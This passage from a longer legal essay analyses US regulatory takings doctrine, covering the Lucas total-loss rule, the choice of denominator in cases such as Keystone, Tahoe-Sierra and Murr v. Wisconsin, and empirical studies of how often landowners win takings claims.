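Scalia's exception covers what he called background principles, the limits that property and nuisance law already place on an owner's title. For example, if filling in a lakebed would flood the neighbours' land, the state can refuse a permit without compensating the owner, even if filling was the only profitable use of the land. The neighbours could already have stopped the work in court. In Lucas's case, however, the South Carolina Supreme Court found no common-law rule that would have let the Coastal Council stop him from building his houses.

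To decide whether a use was already unlawful, a court considers how much harm the use would do, how valuable and suitable to the place it is, and how easily someone could avoid the harm. If similar owners have long used their land in the same way, or may still do so, the use was probably lawful. The houses next door to Lucas's lots therefore made it harder for South Carolina to argue that building on them was already unlawful.

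State judges make this decision, since property and nuisance are matters of state law. They cannot simply accept a legislature's statement that a use is against the public interest. The state must show that an "objectively reasonable application of relevant precedents" would rule out the use.

Judges apply those precedents to facts, and both the facts and what people know about them can change. Scalia's example was a nuclear power plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The state can order the owner to remove it without paying for the loss, because running a plant there was always unlawful, even though nobody knew about the fault. By the same reasoning, better evidence about erosion might one day lead judges to treat a beach house as a nuisance.

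The land can change too. *McQueen Takings Case*, a summary by the South Carolina Environmental Law Project, describes two lots that their owner bought in the 1960s and never built on. By 1991, when he applied to protect them with bulkheads, they had washed away into salt marsh and mud flats. In 2003 the state's highest court held that refusing him a permit was not a taking. The result is consistent with Scalia's instruction to judge a proposed use by the land's present condition.

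A legislature cannot make a lawful use unlawful simply by declaring it so, and thereby wipe out all beneficial use of the land, without paying. Stevens complained that this froze the common law. He argued that legislatures must be able to redefine property as people learn more, and that a state might now have to pay for banning asbestos cigarettes. That example is weak because a cigarette factory can usually make something else, and Scalia suggested that a general ban on making a product might not be a taking even if it destroyed the land's value. Stevens's objection is stronger on the coast, where a ban on building can easily leave a lot with no other use. Kennedy also thought nuisance law was too narrow a limit there. He would have asked what an owner could reasonably expect in light of the whole legal tradition and the special fragility of coastal land.

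Scalia wrote that a state cannot "newly" legislate such a severe limit without paying the owner, but he did not say when a law stops being new. Where restrictions accumulate over decades, a court might therefore come to treat the earlier ones as limits on what each later buyer acquired.

### The gap between 95 and 100 percent

Stevens called the rule "wholly arbitrary" because an owner who loses 100 percent of a property's value recovers all of it, while one who loses 95 percent may recover nothing. If a town forbids all use of a lot worth $1 million, it must pay the owner $1 million. If the town instead allows a small use worth $50,000, the owner has to rely on the balancing test and, if the claim fails, is left with a lot worth $50,000. The owner would then have been $950,000 better off under a total ban, and the town saves $1 million by allowing the small use.

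Scalia replied that Stevens was wrong to assume the second owner gets nothing. That owner can still bring a claim under *Penn Central*, where the size of the loss and the owner's expectations both count. Scalia conceded that some of these claims would fail, but thought this no stranger than what happens when a state builds a highway. An owner whose land the state takes for the road is paid in full, while a neighbour whose land loses 95 percent of its value because of the road gets nothing.

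The comparison shows that takings law already contained such gaps, but it doesn't show that the Court should have added another. Scalia's other point depends on the balancing test, which gives an owner who has lost 95 percent of the property's value no assurance of winning. Regulators can also exploit the gap by permitting just enough use to prevent a total loss.

Some regulators apparently avoid the rule by leaving owners some use of their land. James Burling, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues governments on behalf of owners, told Reilly that coastal regulators rarely refuse a permit completely and instead approve smaller or fewer houses, allowing what they consider "the minimum economically viable use". Amy Armstrong, an environmental lawyer in South Carolina, agreed that regulators there were afraid to refuse permits and said she had heard people threaten them with takings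 claims. Robert Young, a coastal geologist, thought *Lucas* had mattered much less than the political power of the oceanfront tax base. These are impressions rather than measurements, but the agreement between Burling and Armstrong carries some weight because they are usually on opposite sides.

The decision may also have made partial losses harder to recover. Richard Lazarus, a law professor who helped represent South Carolina, told Reilly that courts had read it to imply that there was no taking if the owner still had something, and that they nearly always decided the owner did. Lazarus thought the case might have led to fewer findings of a taking overall. That reading contradicts Scalia's own reply to Stevens, in which he assumed that an owner with a 95 percent loss would still have a serious claim.

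### Loss of use and loss of value

Scalia's rule refers to the loss of economically beneficial use, but the trial judge had found that Lucas's lots had no value, and the opinion treats loss of use and loss of value as much the same. Land that nobody may use can still have a price, as in the Federal Circuit's *Lost Tree Village Corporation v. United States* (2015).

Lost Tree had built a gated community with two golf courses on the Florida coast. It also owned Plat 57, just under five acres of wetland and submerged land, which it had no plans to develop until 2002. The town and the state then approved a house lot there, but in 2004 the Army Corps of Engineers refused the federal permit needed to fill the wetland. The two sides' appraisers nearly agreed on the figures, so the trial court averaged them:

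- value with the permit, after subtracting development costs: $4,245,387.93
- value without the permit: $27,500
- loss: $4,217,887.93, or about 99.4 percent

The government argued that this was not a total taking because Plat 57 was still worth $27,500. Lost Tree argued that only use matters. The Federal Circuit took a position between the two by considering where the remaining value came from. The $27,500 reflected the land's environmental worth as wetland rather than any use an owner could make of it. The court therefore found that no economic value was left, and the government had to pay for the full loss, with interest.

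Under this approach, a total taking depends on whether the owner has any economic use left, not on whether the loss passes a threshold somewhere between 95 and 99.4 percent. The court distinguished *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), in which a claimed loss of 93 percent was not total, on the ground that the owner could still build a substantial house. Suppose two plots have each fallen in value from $1 million to $10,000, a loss of 99 percent. If one still earns rent from grazing, its owner must go through the balancing test, but if the other must lie idle and is worth $10,000 only as scenery, its owner can claim a total taking.

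The government also argued that Lost Tree could sell Plat 57 and that selling is itself an economic use. The court saw no evidence that anyone would buy a plot of stagnant pools and isolated mounds. More fundamentally, it held that selling land is not a use of it when the land has no underlying economic use. Logging or grazing benefits people while they own the land, whereas a sale requires them to give it up. The court distinguished an earlier case about a fisherman who could no longer use his nets in the Atlantic swordfish fishery. He could sell them, but only because a buyer could fish with them elsewhere.

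If a sale did count, the rule would hardly ever apply, since almost any land can be sold for some price. The court also noted that speculators might pay for idle land simply because its owner could sue for a total taking, and their offers would then defeat the lawsuit by proving that the land had value.

The government had the opposite worry, that speculators would buy restricted land cheaply, apply for a permit they expected the government to refuse, and sue. The court answered that real investors do not put money into undevelopable land and long, uncertain lawsuits. That answer is less convincing, because a speculator who bought the land for $27,500 and had even a one-in-twenty chance of winning $4.2 million would hold a claim worth about $210,000 before legal costs.

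Courts that look at use must still decide how small a use can be before it stops counting. Blackmun cited state courts that had found economic value in land fit only for recreation or camping, and by that standard Lucas's lots would easily have counted as having economic value. Courts must also decide how much land to consider. In a footnote to *Lucas*, Scalia admitted that his rule does not specify the property against which a loss is measured. Lost Tree had lost its first trial because the judge counted a nearby developed plot and scattered wetlands along with Plat 57, which reduced the loss to 58.4 percent. The company won only after the Federal Circuit told him to consider Plat 57 alone.

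## Choosing the property against which the loss is measured

Suppose a town bans all use of an acre of marsh that was worth $100,000 as building land, leaving it worthless. If the owner has no other land there, the ban has destroyed 100 percent of the property's value. That is a total taking, and the town must pay $100,000. But suppose the owner also has the nine dry acres next to the marsh, each worth $100,000. The ban still costs the owner $100,000, but the ten acres together were worth $1 million, so a court may treat it as a 10 percent loss. The claim then falls under the balancing test, where it will almost certainly fail.

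Both owners have lost the use of the same acre and the same amount of money, but the denominator differs. The denominator, also called the relevant parcel, is the unit of property against which a court measures the loss. The law professor Frank Michelman introduced the word "denominator" in 1967. The choice of denominator matters for restrictions on use but not for physical takings, which require payment no matter how much other land the owner has. Glicksman (2017) writes in *Murr v. Wisconsin* that the question of which denominator to use has plagued the Supreme Court for nearly a century and produced conflicting answers.

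Owners who sue have a reason to make the denominator small. They can treat the part of their property that a rule affects as separate property and claim to have lost all of it. The law professor Margaret Radin called this "conceptual severance" in 1988, according to *Dueling Denominators and the Demise of Lucas* (Sterk, 2018). If courts always allowed it, nearly every restriction would be a total taking, because a restriction removes all of the right to do what it forbids. The Supreme Court has usually refused to let owners divide property by right or by period of time, but it has found adjoining pieces of land harder to deal with.

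### Air rights and pillars of coal

Brennan wrote that a court must consider "the parcel as a whole", not divide it into segments and ask whether the owner has lost all rights in one of them. He therefore refused to measure Penn Central's loss against the air above the terminal alone. A year later, in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court described ownership as a bundle of rights and held that the loss of one strand, in that case the right to sell, is not a taking if the owner keeps the rest.

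In *Keystone Bituminous Coal Assn. v. DeBenedictis* (1987), the Court applied the same reasoning to coal and upheld a Pennsylvania law much like the one in *Mahon*. The law, the Subsidence Act, protected certain buildings, cemeteries and bodies of water from sinking ground, and state rules generally required mining companies to leave half the coal beneath these sites. The companies reported that to comply, they had left just under 27 million tons in 13 mines between 1966 and 1982. Those mines held more than 1.46 billion tons, so the Act kept less than 2 percent of the coal in the ground. The share was 1 percent or less in seven of the mines and 9.4 percent in the worst affected. Even without the Act, the companies could profitably mine only about 75 percent of their underground coal.

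The companies wanted the Court to consider only the 27 million tons of coal that they owned but could not mine. They had no other use for that coal, so they argued that their loss was total. The majority thought this reasoning would make too many land-use rules count as takings. A rule against building within ten feet of a boundary would be a taking of the ten-foot strip, and a rule that a house may cover only a third of its lot would be a taking of the other two-thirds.

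This was essentially the comparison Brandeis had asked for in *Mahon*. Holmes had written there that the earlier law made it commercially impracticable to mine "certain coal". The majority tried to reconcile the two opinions by taking him to mean that the law had made the company's anthracite mining as a whole unprofitable. That is a strained reading, though the company had made strong claims of that kind. Rehnquist, dissenting with three other justices, thought the differences between the two cases "verge on the trivial".

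The companies' other argument, which was harder to dismiss, was that the Act had destroyed their support estate, a separate interest in land that apparently only Pennsylvania recognises. The coal company in *Mahon* had also invoked it. The majority replied that takings law does not depend on such "legalistic distinctions", and that the support estate is useful only to someone who also owns the coal or the surface. Its value is therefore part of the value of whichever of those the owner holds. This reasoning makes economic sense, but it lets a federal court disregard a division that state law recognised and companies had relied on in their deeds for generations.

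*Keystone* leaves open whether an owner with better evidence would win. The companies had challenged the Act as written, before proving what it did to any particular property. They did not identify a single mine that had become unprofitable, and nobody knew what share of their support estates the Act affected. The majority said the companies would have lost even if the support estate had been the denominator. In *Hodel v. Irving*, decided the same year, the Court did isolate one right, in effect treating the right to leave property to one's heirs as the denominator.

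### A building freeze at Lake Tahoe

Owners have also tried to divide property by time. A regional planning agency stopped development on land around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, for 32 months. The owners argued that they had no use of their land during those months, so the agency had taken 32 months of ownership in full. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

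The U.S. Supreme Court (2002) reasoned that an interest in land has limits in time as well as space, and that a court must consider both. Most landowners own their land indefinitely. A permanent ban on all use takes that whole interest, but a temporary ban does not, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. If money earns 5 percent a year, for example, the use of land for the next 32 months makes up about 12 percent of the value of owning it forever. The 32-month freeze was therefore a 100 percent loss measured against its own length and roughly a 12 percent loss measured against indefinite ownership. Using the length of the freeze would also be circular, because the regulation would define the property it was said to have taken.

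Stevens, who wrote for the majority, also argued that if governments had to pay for every delay, routine procedures such as issuing building permits would become too expensive or officials would decide too hastily. Owners can still claim under the balancing test that a delay is a taking, and the length of the delay is one consideration.

The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Lucas*. A state that permanently bans all use of land and repeals the ban after 32 months must pay for those months, but a state that announces a 32-month freeze may owe nothing, even though both owners lose the use of their land for the same length of time. One justification is that buyers will still pay for land under a freeze if they know when it will end. But the distinction gives governments a reason to describe their restrictions as temporary.

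### The Murrs' two lots

The owners in all these cases were dividing property they held as one piece. *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) concerned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River with separate histories. The Murr parents bought Lot F in 1960, built a cabin there and transferred the lot to the family's plumbing company. In 1963 they bought Lot E in their own names. According to the Federalist Society's *Finding the Denominator in Regulatory Takings Cases*, they meant it as an investment, and it stayed empty. Each lot covers about 1.25 acres, but a steep bluff cuts through both, and together they have only 0.98 acres suitable for building.

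Congress protected the lower part of the river in 1972. Wisconsin then adopted rules requiring at least one acre of buildable land for each building site. A grandfather clause let owners build on smaller lots that were owned separately from adjoining land on January 1, 1976. A merger provision stopped anyone who owned two adjoining undersized lots from selling or developing them separately. The four Murr children received Lot F in 1994 and Lot E in 1995, which brought the lots under common ownership. About ten years later, they wanted to sell Lot E to pay for moving the cabin on Lot F. The county refused to make an exception, and they sued, claiming that the state and county had taken Lot E.

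The valuations in the case were:

- both lots together, under the restrictions: $698,300
- both lots as two separate building sites: $771,000
- Lot F alone, with its cabin: $373,000
- Lot E alone, with no right to build: $40,000

An appraiser for the state and county supplied the first three figures, and the family's appraiser supplied the last. If both lots form the denominator, the merger rule cost the family $72,700, or 9.4 percent. If Lot E alone is the denominator, the loss is about 90 percent, because the lot appears to have been worth about $398,000 as a building site ($771,000 minus the value of Lot F) and fell to $40,000. The family could have argued that the loss was 100 percent, because the $40,000 assumed a separate sale that the rules did not allow.

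Justice Kennedy, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, put the lots together. A court should ask whether reasonable expectations about ownership would lead a landowner to anticipate that the law would treat the land as one parcel or as several. It should consider three factors:

- how state and local law treats the land, especially how it bounds or divides it, which deserves substantial weight
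- the land's physical characteristics, including its layout, its surroundings and whether regulation there was likely
- the land's value under the regulation, especially whether restricting one piece makes the owner's other land more valuable

The merger provision had merged the lots into one under state law, and it applied only because the family had voluntarily brought them into common ownership. The lots also shared their longest edge, and their narrow shape, rough terrain and position on a regulated river made limits on their use predictable. Finally, Kennedy thought each lot added to the value of the other, because owning both gave the family more privacy, more room for recreation and a choice of where to put a house. Together the lots were worth $698,300, while the separate values of Lot F with its cabin and Lot E without building rights added up to $413,000.

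The comparison of values is weaker than it looks because combining the lots adds value only if a court first accepts the restriction that the owners are challenging. The $40,000 figure is Lot E's value after the rule had removed the right to build there. With that right, the lots were worth $771,000 as two sites and only $698,300 as one, so joining them reduced their value.

Once the Court had chosen both lots as the denominator, it easily rejected the claim. There was no total taking, because the family could still build a larger house. The claim also failed under *Penn Central*, because the loss was under 10 percent, the rules were in place before the children owned the lots, and the restriction was part of a joint federal, state and local effort to preserve the river.

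The family's lawyer opened the oral argument by pointing out that anyone else in the world who owned Lot E could have sold or developed it. Sterk answers that the parents had been free to build on Lot E or sell it to someone who would. The merger provision removed only their power to pass it to the owner of the neighbouring lot with the building right intact. Sterk therefore thinks the claim had no merit whichever denominator the Court used. That seems right, though it is hard on children who received the lots as gifts and may not have known that they would lose the building right by accepting the second.

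Kennedy's factor about value matters more to large developers than to families with two lots. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *Murr v. Wisconsin* gives the example of a developer who divides 100 acres into 100 one-acre lots and then finds that environmental rules protect three of them. A court could see this as a total taking of three lots or as a 3 percent limitation on the whole. If keeping the three lots wild makes the other 97 more attractive to buyers, the government has a good argument for treating all 100 as one property. The comment cautions against letting this factor decide a case alone, since developers will argue that lots can't be combined without it and governments will argue that it is enough to combine them.

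### Lot lines or expectations

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito, dissented because he objected to the majority's method, though the result did not trouble him. In his view, a court should first identify the property, then ask whether the government has taken it, and finally work out the payment. He thought state law should define the property in all but the most exceptional cases, because it already sets the boundaries between parcels for tax, sale and inheritance. A neighbouring lot could still matter at the second step, for instance as evidence of how the owner expected to use the restricted one. Roberts would have sent the case back for the Wisconsin courts to decide whether Lots E and F were separate under the state's ordinary property law.

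His main worry was that a government could use its own regulation to enlarge the denominator. Suppose someone buys a landlocked lot and a beach lot from different sellers, and the state then bans all use of the beach lot to protect nesting turtles. If the beach lot alone is the denominator, the owner has a strong claim that the ban is a total taking. Under Kennedy's test, the state can argue that the two lots are one parcel, and if it succeeds, the owner must "roll the dice" under the balancing test. The state can also use the rule's reasonableness twice, first to argue that the owner should have foreseen the rule, so the parcel should be large, and then to argue that the rule is reasonable because so much of the parcel remains usable.

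Kennedy replied that state law had created both the lot lines and the merger provision. The family wanted the Court to enforce only the part of Wisconsin law that helped them. Making lot lines decisive would also have threatened merger provisions across the country, which local governments had used for nearly a century to gradually reduce the number of undersized lots. A brief listed more than 100 examples. Some states let owners adjust lot lines with little supervision, so owners who expected a regulation could redraw their lots to concentrate the loss. Roberts answered that courts could easily detect such manoeuvres.

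Kennedy also rejected Wisconsin's proposal to let state law alone define the parcel, because he worried that governments, too, could manipulate the definition. A state could pass a law combining everything a person owned in different parts of the state into one parcel, restrict some of it, and defend itself by pointing to the value of the rest.

Roberts's objection to the double counting is persuasive. Under Kennedy's test, courts consider what regulation an owner should have expected, and under *Penn Central* they consider nearly the same thing again. The Harvard comment defends this by arguing that courts that ignore the links between two lots when choosing the denominator may be unable to consider them later. But Roberts would have considered those links at the later stage, so the defence does not answer his objection.

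But his own rule is less simple than he suggested. Sterk points out that Wisconsin's tax law lets assessors value adjoining lots as one parcel, while its condominium law lets a single unit consist of areas that do not touch. "Ordinary" property law therefore contains several definitions of a parcel, and a judge needs some purpose in mind to choose among them.

Garnett, writing for the Cato Institute, called Kennedy's factors malleable and "decidedly pro-government". Seifter (2017), in *Opinion analysis*, was less sure the choice of test would change many outcomes, because judges who started with a single lot would still have wide discretion under *Penn Central*.

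### Selling off the unrestricted land

One way to test a rule for choosing the denominator is to ask whether an owner could manipulate it. The owner of the marsh and nine dry acres has a weak claim because the loss is only 10 percent. Suppose this owner sells the dry land for $900,000, keeps the marsh and sues for a total taking. If the denominator is whatever the plaintiff owns on the day of the lawsuit, the sale turns a claim that would probably fail into one worth $100,000.

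Scalia had suggested in footnote 7 of *Lucas* that the answer might lie in how state property law had shaped the owner's reasonable expectations, and particularly in whether it recognised and protected the interest that had lost value. He rejected as "extreme" the New York courts' idea of counting Penn Central's other holdings near the terminal. The footnote seems to help the owner of the marsh, since state law protects an acre with its own deed. A court could reply that the owner's expectations were formed when all ten acres were together, but the footnote does not give a date for judging expectations.

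Roberts's rule works well if the marsh was always a separate lot, because the marsh would have been the denominator even before the sale, and selling the dry land would not help the owner's claim. If the ten acres were a single lot, the owner would have to divide it first. Sterk observes that this usually requires official approval, which takes time and money. But Wisconsin's subdivision statute covers only divisions into five or more parcels. Roberts would leave courts to catch anyone who split a lot to improve a claim. Courts could easily do this when the sale comes a week before the lawsuit, but they would struggle when the owner had ordinary reasons to sell.

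Kennedy's test lets a court disregard the new boundary and ask what an owner of all ten acres would have expected. But its third factor concerns the effect on the owner's other holdings, and after the sale the owner has none. A judge could still count the dry acres based on reasonable expectations, but the test doesn't require it.

Sterk argues that there is no single correct denominator because the two takings tests have different purposes. *Penn Central* is about fairness to owners, so it makes sense to ask whether they earned a reasonable return on everything they invested. *Lucas* is meant to stop governments from using regulation to avoid condemning land, so how much other land the owner has should not matter. In Sterk's example, a state bans building on two acres of a 20-acre tract to protect a rare butterfly. All 20 acres are the right denominator for judging the owner's return, but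 using them under *Lucas* would let the state get a two-acre nature reserve without buying it. Sterk expects *Murr* to defeat many claims of total loss because a court can now add neighbouring land that remains usable to the denominator.

Sterk's distinction deals with the marsh better than the other approaches do, because selling the rest of the land does not improve the owner's claim. When the court considers the owner's return, it can count the $900,000 from the sale. Sterk cites Michigan and Maryland courts that suggested counting land an owner had already sold. When the court considers whether there was a total taking, it looks at the marsh alone, whether or not the owner sells the rest.

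Under this approach, more owners could claim total takings, so courts would need to limit how small a piece of land can be used to measure the loss. The law professor John Fee proposed that the piece must have had an economically viable use of its own before the regulation. This would exclude a ten-foot strip along a boundary but include an acre fit for a house. In the *Lost Tree* case, the Federal Circuit instead asked whether the owner had treated the plot as a separate economic unit. This test is easier to manipulate, because owners can change how they treat their land.

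Sterk's approach would also address a complaint about fairness between owners. If 30 people each own an acre and a town wants two of the acres left open, it has to buy them. If one person owns all 30, the town may be able to forbid building on two of them without paying. The Claremont Institute's brief in *Murr v. State of Wisconsin* (2016) called this discriminatory. There is a reason to treat the large owner differently when the open land raises the value of the owner's other 28 acres, but not when it mainly benefits people elsewhere.

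Danaya Wright's *A New Time for Denominators* (2004) argues for taking account of how a holding changes over time. In an example from Sterk, a town lets a developer build on a large tract in stages without ever asking for open space, then forbids building on the last 100 acres of waterfront. Sterk thinks this looks like a transfer of wealth from the developer to the neighbours, so a court might consider the 100 acres alone. On Wright's view, a court might instead find that the developer's earlier building had created the need to keep the rest open. If houses on the nine dry acres had left the marsh as the only place for floodwater to go, the same reasoning would justify counting those acres even after the owner had sold them.

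An approach based on history also works when the owner sells the marsh instead of the dry land. A buyer who pays almost nothing for the marsh can still sue, because under *Palazzolo* a sale after the restriction does not by itself end a claim. But if the court takes into account that the marsh was once part of a larger property, the buyer's claim is no better than the seller's was.

It is hard to decide how far back to look when counting an owner's property. If a court counts everything the owner held when the restriction took effect, selling land afterward will not make the loss look proportionally larger. But an owner who saw the restriction coming could already have sold the land it would not affect. Looking back further would catch that owner, but also others who sold years earlier for unrelated reasons. If the state tightens its rules several times while an owner is selling land, the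 loss from each restriction may be measured against different holdings.

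## How often owners win

In published studies, owners won between 1.6 percent and 13.4 percent of takings claims against regulation. Much of that spread comes from which cases each researcher chose to count. Owners win considerably more often when they sue over something else a government has done to their land, such as flooding it.

### Regulation and other government action

In *An empirical study of implicit takings*, Krier and Sterk (2016) examined more than 2,000 reported decisions by state and lower federal courts from 1979 to 2012. Owners won 30.3 to 33.3 percent of their claims over flooding and over damage from government-run services such as roads, airports and sewers. Their success rate against regulation was less than a third of that, so it cannot have been much above 10 percent.

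Owners who showed only that a regulation had reduced their land's value almost never won. Successful claims nearly always involved interference with an existing use. Owners did best against bans on nonconforming uses, which are uses that began lawfully but that later zoning forbids, and against rules that made them spend money to continue what they were already doing. If a new rule shuts down an owner's working business, as happened to Hadacheck, that owner therefore seems more likely to win today than one who loses just as much from a ban on future building.

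Even these modest figures overstate owners' success. Higher courts reversed 9 of the 20 decisions for owners in cases about tenant protection, and reversed or vacated 3 of the 5 in cases about temporary building freezes. Krier and Sterk's breakdown by type of regulation also excludes claims that courts dismissed as premature.

Owners may do worse against regulation than against physical damage, such as flooding, because of who makes the decisions. Elected councils and boards that hold public hearings make many local land-use rules, and judges tend to defer to them. The officials and junior employees whose work floods a field answer less directly to voters, so judges look harder at what they did. A claim over a flood also resembles an ordinary injury claim, and judges often ask what caused the damage and whether the government was at fault, as they would if a private company had done it. Only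 about a fifth of the state decisions on damage from government services cited any Supreme Court takings case.

### Success rates under each test

Owners won about one in eight cases in two counts of claims under the *Penn Central* balancing test, made about 20 years apart. *Do Owners Have a Fair Chance of Prevailing* (Hubbard, Deery and colleagues, 2004) examined a random tenth of the 1,329 cases that had cited *Penn Central* by August 2002. Courts reached the merits of the takings claim in 82 of them, and owners won 11, or 13.4 percent. *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings* (Blevins, 2025) reviewed 235 state cases. Owners won 28 of those, or 11.9 percent, after any appeal.

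Blevins works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that represents property owners, including the Michigan gym in its petition. The foundation had an interest in showing that owners do badly, but the figure is close to the earlier one. Hubbard and colleagues did not think their own data proved the test unfair. Blevins also found that no owner won when the court relied on economic impact alone, which fits Krier and Sterk's finding on loss of value. Wins more often depended on the character of the government's action, and several depended on a burden that fell much more heavily on one owner than on others.

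Owners very rarely win under the rule for total loss. *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas* (Brown and Merriam 2017) reports 28 successful claims in more than 1,700 cases over 25 years, a success rate of 1.6 percent. But the 1,700 were all the cases in a legal database that had cited *Lucas* by March 2017, and a court can cite *Lucas* without deciding whether there was a total taking. The success rate of actual claims must therefore be higher, though probably still very low. Hubbard and colleagues report a rate below 3 percent from a smaller sample. The count of 28, just over one win a year nationwide, is more reliable than the percentage. Brown and Merriam think the rule now matters mainly because it rewards owners who arrange their holdings by private agreement to keep the denominator small.

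Owners won 24 of 366 regulatory takings cases in the federal courts of appeals from the mid-1970s to 2023, or 6.6 percent, according to Thrasher's *Daunting Odds* (2025). The count leaves out the Federal Circuit. Thrasher, then a law student, found the cases through a single database search for "regulatory takings", which could have missed opinions that discuss the issue in other words.

Owners' success rate ranged from zero in the Third Circuit and the D.C. Circuit to 21.4 percent in the Eleventh, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Most of these differences could easily be due to chance because the numbers are so small. The D.C. Circuit had decided only eight cases, and at the average rate owners would have won about half a case. The Eleventh Circuit's 6 wins in 28 cases are harder to attribute to chance, since the average rate would give about two. Thrasher considered whether political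 conservatism explained the difference, but noted that the Fifth Circuit, which has a more conservative reputation, had a rate of only 10 percent.

### Suits followed to the end

All these counts rely on written decisions, so they miss most settlements. In *The Realities of Takings Litigation*, Owen (2022) addressed this by tracing 472 takings cases from complaint to final outcome, all filed against the United States between 2000 and 2014. Owen could not obtain about a tenth of the settlements, and some cases were still open. The study also leaves out suits against state and local governments, which make most land-use rules.

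Most of the plaintiffs sued over physical takings. The largest group owned land along disused railway lines. Many railway companies had bought only a right to run trains across private land, and some of these rights ended when the trains stopped. When a federal programme let such a line become a public path, the owners sued and usually won.

| Kind of case | Cases | Successes | Pending or unknown |
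|---|---|---|---|
| Railway lines turned into trails | 108 | 80 | 14 |
| Military flights over land | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Flooding | 35 | 9 | 6 |
| Regulatory permits | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Mining regulation | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Water rights | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Only four claims over regulation succeeded, including Lost Tree's. The success rate depends on which cases are counted. Four is less than 1 percent of all 472 cases, but about 17 percent of the 23 that were decided under the balancing test or the total-loss rule.

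Courts dismissed many of the other cases without reaching either test. They threw out 49 because the plaintiff did not own the property interest that the government had allegedly taken, and 39 because the plaintiff had sued too late. *Per Se Non-Takings* (Davidson and Mulvaney, 2025) describes a vast body of law in which courts refuse takings claims by applying rules rather than balancing. If this is right, replacing the balancing test with firmer rules would not necessarily help owners.

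Counting settlements can greatly raise the share of cases in which owners receive money. The General Accounting Office (2003), in *Regulatory Takings*, examined 44 lawsuits against four federal agencies that ended within a three-year period and that the Justice Department classed as regulatory takings cases. Judges awarded compensation in only two, for a total of $4.2 million, but the government settled another 12 for $32.3 million. Plaintiffs therefore received money in 32 percent of the cases, although judges awarded it in fewer than 5 percent. In one case, the government paid $880,000 after the Army Corps of Engineers refused a permit to fill a wetland for a medical centre, even though the Corps's own assessment had concluded that the refusal was not a taking.

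Those 14 payments in three years are hard to reconcile with Owen's four successes among suits filed over 15 years. The earlier cases mostly came from a different period. The Justice Department also apparently used a looser definition of a regulatory taking, because its list included a dispute over who owned the minerals in a national forest. Owen counted a settlement as a success only if the takings claim seemed to be an important reason for it.

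### What a success rate cannot show

Suppose 100 owners in a town face severe restrictions, and 20 of them have strong claims. The town grants 15 of the 20 variances, which are permissions to depart from a zoning rule. The other five sue, as do 40 owners with weak claims, and the courts uphold four claims, all of them strong. Owners win only 4 of the 45 cases, or about 9 percent, even though 19 of the 20 with strong claims get relief.

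In a harsher town that grants no variances, all 20 owners with strong claims sue, along with 25 of the others, and the courts again uphold only four claims. The success rate is still about 9 percent, but 16 owners with strong claims get no relief.

Owners with weak claims often have good reason to sue. If a case costs $100,000 and could bring in $2 million, a one-in-ten chance is worth taking. In Owen's study, the few plaintiffs who won over federal permits received an average of $4.8 million each, compared with about $88,000 for those who won over railway trails. In 64 of the 71 cases that owners lost in Hubbard and colleagues' sample, a lot of money was at stake or something had made the claim cheaper to bring, such as a group sharing the costs. Owners bring so many failed claims of total loss partly because adding one to a claim under the balancing test costs little.

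Hubbard and colleagues also pointed out that if courts became much more generous to owners, more owners would sue, including some with weaker claims. Owners would then win more cases in total, but their success rate might stay about the same. Low rates are also normal in challenges to government decisions. In the year to March 2001, federal appeals courts reversed only 7.9 percent of the administrative decisions that came before them.

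The number of lawsuits is no easier to interpret. Courts reported only about 55 decisions a year citing *Penn Central*, while zoning alone produces at least tens of thousands of decisions a year that affect land. Owners may stay out of court because they expect to lose, or because the zoning board gave them what they wanted. Court records also miss cases where officials softened a rule because they feared a lawsuit, as the coastal regulators did when they allowed smaller houses so that their rules would not cause a total taking under *Lucas*.

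### Two explanations for the low rates

Blevins thinks owners lose because the doctrine doesn't adequately protect them. State courts often expect owners to foresee that rules will tighten, but treat any hope that rules will loosen as speculation. They also reject claims because a law has a good purpose, despite *Lingle*. More than half of the appellate decisions did not consider all three *Penn Central* factors.

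That last complaint is the weakest, since a judge may reasonably stop once one factor decides the case. The other two are more serious because they concern the reasons judges gave, which a mix of strong and weak claims cannot account for. Krier and Sterk likewise found that state courts were often ignorant of Supreme Court takings doctrine or indifferent to it, and in some circumstances gave owners less protection than it requires.

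But Krier and Sterk conclude from the low rates that state courts rely mostly on politics to protect owners, and are most likely to step in when the officials responsible answer least to voters. Local governments do grant much of what owners ask for. Hubbard and colleagues cite a South Carolina survey in which local governments approved 76 percent of requests for variances and 74 percent of requests for rezoning. Studies elsewhere found that zoning boards granted between 50 and almost 90 percent of variance requests. Of 6,221 development applications that South Carolina owners filed in 2001, only 31 led to an appeal. Large companies also seem to manage without takings law. Owen found only three cases involving a Fortune 1000 company, and suspects that sophisticated businesses have better ways of settling disputes with regulators.

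Owners as a group may gain when courts side with the government. Chen and Yeh (2016) found in a working paper that precedents favouring governments in regulatory takings cases raised economic growth and property values. But higher average values do not help an owner whose land has lost most of its value, and the Court in *Armstrong* was concerned with such owners.

The political explanation fits ordinary zoning disputes fairly well, but approval rates have a selection problem too, because owners may ask only for what they expect a board to allow. A high rate therefore does not show that the board was afraid of being sued. Politics protects an owner least when a restriction on that owner pleases everyone else, as a landmark designation can. Courts may partly make up for this, since several of the winners in Blevins's sample carried a burden that other owners did not. Approval rates also count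 each application separately, so a town could grant most of the variances owners request while new rules steadily reduce what they can do without one.

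## How restrictions judged one at a time add up

Suppose a lot is worth $1 million and a town restricts its use twelve times over several decades, each time removing 15 percent of whatever value is left. The first rule costs the owner $150,000. The second costs $127,500, because the lot is by then worth only $850,000. If V is the original value, r is the fraction each rule removes and n is the number of rules, then:

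value left = V(1 − r)^n

If twelve rules each take 15 percent of a property's remaining value, a $1 million property ends up worth about $142,000, or 14 percent of its original value. The total loss is close to what Hadacheck suffered. But a court that judged the rules separately would see twelve losses of 15 percent, none of which would come near to a taking.

Real rules seldom combine as the formula predicts. A height limit does no further harm if a density limit already keeps buildings low, so those two rules together do less harm than predicted. Other combinations do more harm than predicted. For example, a wide setback from the road and a ban on building near a stream may each leave room for a house, but not if both rules apply.

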